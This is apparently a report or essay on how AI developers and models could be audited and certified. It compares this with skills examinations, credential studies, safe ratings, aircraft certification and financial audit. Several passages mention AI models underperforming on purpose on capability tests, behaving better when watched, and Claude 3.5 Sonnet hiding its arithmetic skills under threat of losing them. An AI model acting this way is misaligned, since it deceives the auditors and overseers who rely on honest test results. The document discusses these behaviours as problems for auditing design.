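The auditor usually does not know who has relied on a certificate, so it cannot notify them all directly when the certificate is withdrawn. A customer may have read it months ago, and an insurer may have copied its conclusion into a policy file. A public register solves most of this problem if every certificate links to its entry and readers can sign up for alerts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker of companies' policies, auditors and recent audit conclusions. The register should keep withdrawn certificates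 visible, with dates and reasons, so that anyone who relied on one can work out which decisions to revisit.

Those who need direct notice include the regulator, the overseer that accredited the auditor, and insurers and large customers known to rely on the certificate. If the fault is in a test, other auditors who use the same exercises must hear about it too, since their certificates may share the fault. After an incident, the developer should tell the people whose systems the model entered, as Anthropic did in its four cases.

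Under American auditing rules, if an auditor learns after signing that a company's accounts were wrong, and the company will not tell those who rely on them, the auditor must notify the regulator and, where practicable, the people it knows are relying on its report. An AI auditor needs a contractual right to do the same, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent it from explaining why it no longer stands behind its opinion.

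Publishing the full reason for withdrawing a certificate can occasionally do harm. If the reason is a new way to make the model attack networks, publishing it immediately would give criminals the method. The auditor can mark the certificate as suspended the same day, tell the regulator why, and publish the details once the developer has fixed the fault or an agreed deadline has passed.

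## Where skills certification is a good guide and where it misleads

Examining boards and professional bodies have issued and withdrawn skills certificates for much longer than anyone has audited AI developers. They have also had to assess candidates who learned the same skill in different ways and often kept no record of how they learned it.

### Certifying skills that people learned in different ways

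A supervised examination does not assess how candidates learned. They answer comparable questions under the same conditions, an invigilator checks their identities, and a self-taught candidate can pass as well as one who paid for lessons.

Recognition of prior learning gives people qualifications for skills they picked up at work or at home. *European guidelines for validating non-formal and informal learning* (2023), from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, divides the process into four phases. A cook with fifteen years' experience and no diploma would start with identification, in which an adviser helps her work out what she can do. In the documentation phase, she collects proof, such as menus and letters from employers. An assessor then compares her skills with a standard, perhaps by watching her run a kitchen for an evening, and finally an authorised body awards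 the certificate. The standard covers what she knows and can do, wherever she learned it, although the assessor may treat her years in a kitchen as supporting evidence.

Assessors have several methods to choose from, and most have a rough equivalent for AI models.

| Method | Strength with people | Weakness with people | Closest evidence about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Cheap and quick | People often misjudge their own skill | The developer's own claims |
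| Multiple-choice test | Consistent, and cheap once written | Adapts poorly to individuals; bad wording distorts the results | A public benchmark |
| Simulation | Realistic, and can include emergencies | Expensive to prepare | The intrusion exercises |
| Observation at work | Shows skills that are hard to describe | The observer may be biased; one workplace may be unusual | Monitoring logs |
| Reports from colleagues or clients | Cheap, and better with many reports | Depends on whether the reporters are trustworthy | Staff interviews |
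| Portfolio | Combines many kinds of evidence | May lack focus; the candidate picks the contents | A safety case |

Short online credentials are the newest form of skills certification. A single course with a certificate on Coursera, a large online-learning company, typically costs $29 to $99. Camboni and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States has more than a million distinct credentials of all kinds. Employers can't know what each one requires, and Cedefop notes that a certificate's value largely reflects the reputation of whoever awards it.

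### What credentials do for people

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) tested whether recruiters reward a certificate more than a claim without proof. In the experiment, 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, made 22,195 choices between pairs of invented CVs for jobs as office assistants, graphic designers or software engineers. Some CVs didn't mention AI skills, some listed them without proof, and some listed them with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

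AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points, but a certificate added little beyond simply claiming the skills. Among candidates not disadvantaged by age or education, those with a company certificate were chosen 62% of the time and those with a university certificate 61%, and the margins of error overlapped with those for candidates who reported their own skills.

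The researchers' table only weakly supports their finding of a larger benefit from university certificates for office assistants with less education. On the scale their model uses, the certificate's effect is 1.02 and the bare claim's is 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be chance. For older and less educated candidates, the estimated effect of a LinkedIn certificate was smaller than that of a bare claim in all three jobs. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to work with the person they picked.

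*The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) measured job outcomes in a randomised experiment. It covered about 880,000 Coursera learners who had just earned a certificate and who came from developing countries or had no college degree. A random half received reminders to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profiles and an easier way to do so. Among the 36,946 learners whose profiles the researchers could analyse, about 17.3% of the control group reported a new job over the next 8 to 12 months. The reminders raised that by 1 percentage point, or 5.8% (standard error 2.6%), with the clearest gain among learners with the poorest job prospects.

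The reminders increased sharing by only 2.8 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 17 points, but its results show that 17% is the relative increase.) Athey and Palikot estimate that sharing a certificate raised the chance of a new job by 24 points for people who shared because of the reminder. The standard error is 13 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 50 points.

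Everyone in this experiment had earned a certificate, so the experiment measured the value of displaying one. Neither study checked whether certificate holders did the job better. A safety label could likewise win customers for an AI developer without being informative. If customers reward an uncertified claim almost as much as a certified one, as the recruiters did, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for a demanding audit.

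### The argument that a good test is enough

The argument that a good final exam makes the candidate's route of learning irrelevant relies on four premises:

1. The questions are new to the candidate.
2. The candidate tries to do well.
3. The candidate who passes is the same one who later does the work.
4. Somebody has checked the test's scores against later performance.

**New questions.** People can memorise some answers, but someone who works through ten thousand practice problems usually learns the skill. A model may have trained on the test questions and can remember far more of them than a person can. Exams for people may soon have a similar problem. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) warns that public AI models, guided only by published exam materials, can imitate the content and style of secret medical exam questions. Candidates could practise on close copies without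 anyone stealing the originals.

A developer usually knows what an auditor of its processes will ask, because the standards are public. This is harmless when the developer has to do the work to prepare, as when a company starts an incident log because the auditor will ask for one. It is harmful when the company can produce the evidence without doing the work, for example by writing the minutes of six safety meetings the week before the audit.

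Most people taking a skills test want to pass, but someone claiming compensation for a brain injury may gain by failing. Psychologists check for this with memory tests that offer two answers to each question. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, and has only about a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer right out of 50. A much lower score suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. A model may also underperform deliberately, but the intrusion exercises have no equivalent guessing score to compare its result with.

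How hard a developer tries depends on the claim being certified. It will do its best when an auditor examines its record-keeping, but it may be glad if its model fails a test of dangerous abilities.

People's skills change slowly, but a developer can alter a model overnight or copy it thousands of times. One careful examination covers every identical copy, but a mistake in that examination also affects every copy. Suppose 2% of the candidates who pass an examination should have failed. If 1,000 hospitals each hire a different doctor who passed, about 20 will get a bad doctor. If they all use the same model that passed, there is a 98% chance that none of them has a bad model and a 2% chance that they all do. The average number of affected hospitals is the same, but hospitals with good doctors could take patients from the other 20. If every copy of the model had the same fault, there would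 be no unaffected hospital to take them.

A developer changes more slowly than its models, but it can lose its safety team or change owners while its certificate stays the same.

Medicine has unusually good evidence on whether exam scores predict later performance. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,744 American doctors' licensing-exam scores with the outcomes of 150,907 of their hospital patients. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjusting for factors such as the patient's age and illnesses. About 27 patients in 1,000 died, so the difference is roughly two deaths per 1,000. The study came from within the organisation that holds the exam data. It covered practising doctors, so it doesn't show how people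 who failed the exam would have performed.

Checks of this kind apply only to the sort of candidate that researchers studied. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that test designers validate a human test on a sample that should represent the people who will take it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a model's score on such a test therefore need not have its usual meaning. They write a person's answer to question *i* as

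Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Scores are comparable between two groups only if members with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, which statisticians call measurement invariance. Suppose a question asks about an obscure command for breaking into servers. Among people, mostly skilled attackers would know it, so λ is high. A model may know it from reading the manual and still be unable to carry out an attack, so λ is much lower.

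Researchers could check AI tests on AI models instead. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, but comparing test scores with later performance also requires reliable records of what each model did in use. Suppose researchers had such records for 20 models and found a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the intrusion exercises and success in authorised attacks on real networks. The 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77 if the models were independent, but versions of the same model are not. For the six developers that signed the White House Accord, the same correlation between audit results and later safety would have an interval from about −0.52 to 0.93, which is too wide to show whether companies with better audit results were safer.

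### Showing that something is absent or rare

A skills examination shows that an ability is present, and accidents during it tend to cause cautious errors. A competent person may fail because of tiredness, a broken tool or a confusing question, but can sit the exam again. When the claim is that a model *cannot* do something, the same accidents make it more likely to pass. An auditor who gives a model a broken hacking tool may therefore certify a dangerous model.

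A safe's burglary rating is a closer model for the intrusion claim than a driving test, because it specifies the attacker's effort. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has withstood skilled testers with specified tools for 30 minutes of working time. The rating lets a buyer decide whether a burglar would have longer than that, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can ever open the safe.

Employers also rely less on examinations when they care about what someone tends to do. Before giving a person access to military secrets, a government investigates their past, including their debts and foreign contacts, and interviews people who know them. A written exam on loyalty would be nearly useless, because a disloyal candidate would know the right answers. Claims about what an AI model tends to do are hard to test for the same reason, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the model's history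 even if it did perfectly on its final evaluation.

A claim that a model will rarely cause harm needs evidence from a great deal of use. To show with 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one session in a million, an auditor would need about three million independent sessions with no serious harm, and monitoring good enough to detect such harm if it occurred.

### Who loses the licence

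A medical licence protects patients partly because a doctor can lose it. A doctor who earns $200,000 a year and has twenty years left to work could lose $4 million in income, and so has a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking.

Withdrawing a model's certificate can keep it away from customers, but a model has no career to protect, so there is little reason to expect the threat of withdrawal to make it careful. The threat might even encourage concealment, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid its arithmetic skills under threat of losing them.

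The developer bears the financial loss, which may be small, and the people who decided to release the faulty model may lose nothing. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns a tenth of it from one model and has to withdraw that model for three months. It loses $1.25 billion, or 2.5% of a year's revenue, and can soon sell a replacement under a new version number.

Regulators could make the penalty more personal by requiring a named executive to answer for each safety claim. Britain did something similar after the financial crisis. Since 2016, senior bank managers have had defined responsibilities, and regulators can ban them from the industry. A withdrawn certificate should also count against the developer's next model, because otherwise the developer can escape the penalty by changing the model's name.

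### What carries over

Much of the way examiners run tests would work for AI models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that AI tests lack the supervisors, identity checks and appeals that are normal in important human examinations. Their proposed system, PeerBench, would keep questions secret until the test and run every model in the same sealed environment. After each round, the organisers would replace a fixed share of the questions. They could publish the old ones for researchers to examine, but would never use them for scoring again.

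Question writers would also have to publish hashes of the questions and answers before the test. After it, the organisers would reveal a random sample so that others could check that nobody had changed them and look for leaks. This protects the developer as well as the reader, since a hostile examiner could not rewrite the answers after seeing the model's. Wohnig and colleagues want a broad community to write and review questions. That suits mathematics or law better than network intrusion, where each extra reviewer could leak a method of attack.

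An AI developer should have a right of appeal too. If it believes an exercise was impossible, someone other than the original auditor can examine the exercise.

Another rule for human candidates should not carry over to AI developers. Cedefop wants people seeking recognition of prior learning to be able to stop at any point without it counting against them, and to control how others use the results. That is fair to a cook, whose privacy matters and whose failure harms nobody, but it would let an AI developer abandon every audit that was going badly.

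Professional bodies also require members to renew some certificates, because skills fade and good practice changes. AI certificates need renewal because attackers' methods and the system around a model change, even though the model's weights don't degrade.

Supervised probation may be the most useful practice to borrow from skills certification. Junior doctors treat patients while a senior doctor checks their decisions, and newly trained airline pilots fly passengers beside an instructor. A bank could require an employee to approve every change an AI agent makes to the bank's network. If the employee reviews 3,000 independent changes and correctly finds none harmful, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful changes is below about one in 1,000. It could then let the agent make minor changes alone and still require approval for the rest.

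Like a trainee under supervision, a model may behave better when it can tell that someone is checking its work. The bank should therefore keep inspecting a random sample of the model's work after probation ends, and restart probation if the developer replaces the model.

### The reply that human certification is imperfect too

Someone could object that this sets a higher standard for AI than for people, whose certificates are useful despite being far from perfect. The medical evidence supports this objection. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found that several studies only compared one exam's results with another's. Abulela and colleagues found no statistically significant association between patient deaths and board certification, an extra qualification for specialists.

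*Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes a similarly mixed record. In one study of 101,251 elderly heart-attack patients, certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended care, but their patients were no more likely to survive. Another study found fewer deaths among certified doctors' patients. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action, which suggests that the exams measure something relevant to conduct.

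A certificate can be useful without being perfect, provided that true claims pass more often than false ones. But a medical certificate is only one of many protections. Doctors have colleagues who notice mistakes, and a bad doctor can harm only so many patients before somebody asks questions. Abulela and colleagues found that hospitals accounted for about 12% of the variation in patients' risk of death and individual doctors for about 5%. So even for people, the workplace can matter more than the individual. A bank that uses a certified model still needs its own checks, and it shouldn't assume that a model that worked safely in another company's systems will work safely in its own.

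### Aircraft type certification

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design. To get one, the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets detailed rules. Each aircraft then needs only a check that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. AI systems suit this arrangement in one respect, because an inspector can use a hash to confirm that two copies of a model are identical, while two aircraft always differ slightly.

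Aviation regulators also certify that disasters will be rare. A failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through test flights would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model, however, has no parts with known failure rates. A developer can add a second model to monitor the first, but if the two were trained similarly, the same input may cause both to fail.

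The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail even with a strong regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks because it lacks the staff to do them all. The FAA certified the MAX in 2017 as a modified version of the original 737, a 1960s design. The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds.

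Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about a change to MCAS. Congressional investigators published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported potential undue pressure.

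Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. AI developers often make a similar assumption when they say that a person will supervise the system. An auditor should test that assumption with ordinary staff, who have other work to do and don't know when the fault will occur.

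AI auditors will also have to delegate some checks, since developers' staff understand the systems best. But auditors should choose which checks to delegate and repeat a random sample of them. The Boeing 737 MAX also shows why auditors must hear about late changes and shouldn't accept a new model as a minor update just because the developer calls it one.

The FAA was also slow to act on evidence from aircraft in service. After the first MAX crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

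### Financial audit

A financial auditor tests samples of a company's transactions, and the controls meant to prevent mistakes, to give an opinion on whether its accounts are free of important errors. Most of these transactions are in the past and left records, so the method best suits claims about process, such as a claim that an AI developer tested every model before release.

Financial auditors can also ask outsiders to confirm what the company tells them. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how much this matters. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably didn't exist. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from the company and a trustee without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

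Many of an AI developer's most important records can't be checked against outside records, because nobody else saw the training run. But a cloud provider can confirm how much computing power the developer rented, and if that is far more than the declared training runs needed, it would be a reason to look for undeclared ones. A developer with its own data centres could supply electricity bills, which are a much rougher check.

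Proof that a developer followed its safety policy doesn't mean the policy is strong enough, just as an unqualified audit opinion on a company's accounts doesn't mean the company is a good investment.

| Model of certification | Claim it fits best | Where it misleads for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examination | The model *can* do something useful, such as answer a bank's customers accurately | Failure doesn't show that an ability is absent |
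| Safe rating | Safeguards withstand a stated amount of attack; with enough elicitation, the model *cannot* do something | Attackers keep improving, and software lets them try again at little cost |
| Vetting and probation | The model does not *tend* to do something | A good record under supervision may not continue without it |
| Aircraft type certification | A fixed product is safe under stated conditions | Nobody can calculate the risk from a model's parts, and developers change products often |
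| Financial audit | The company followed its stated process | The process itself may be inadequate |
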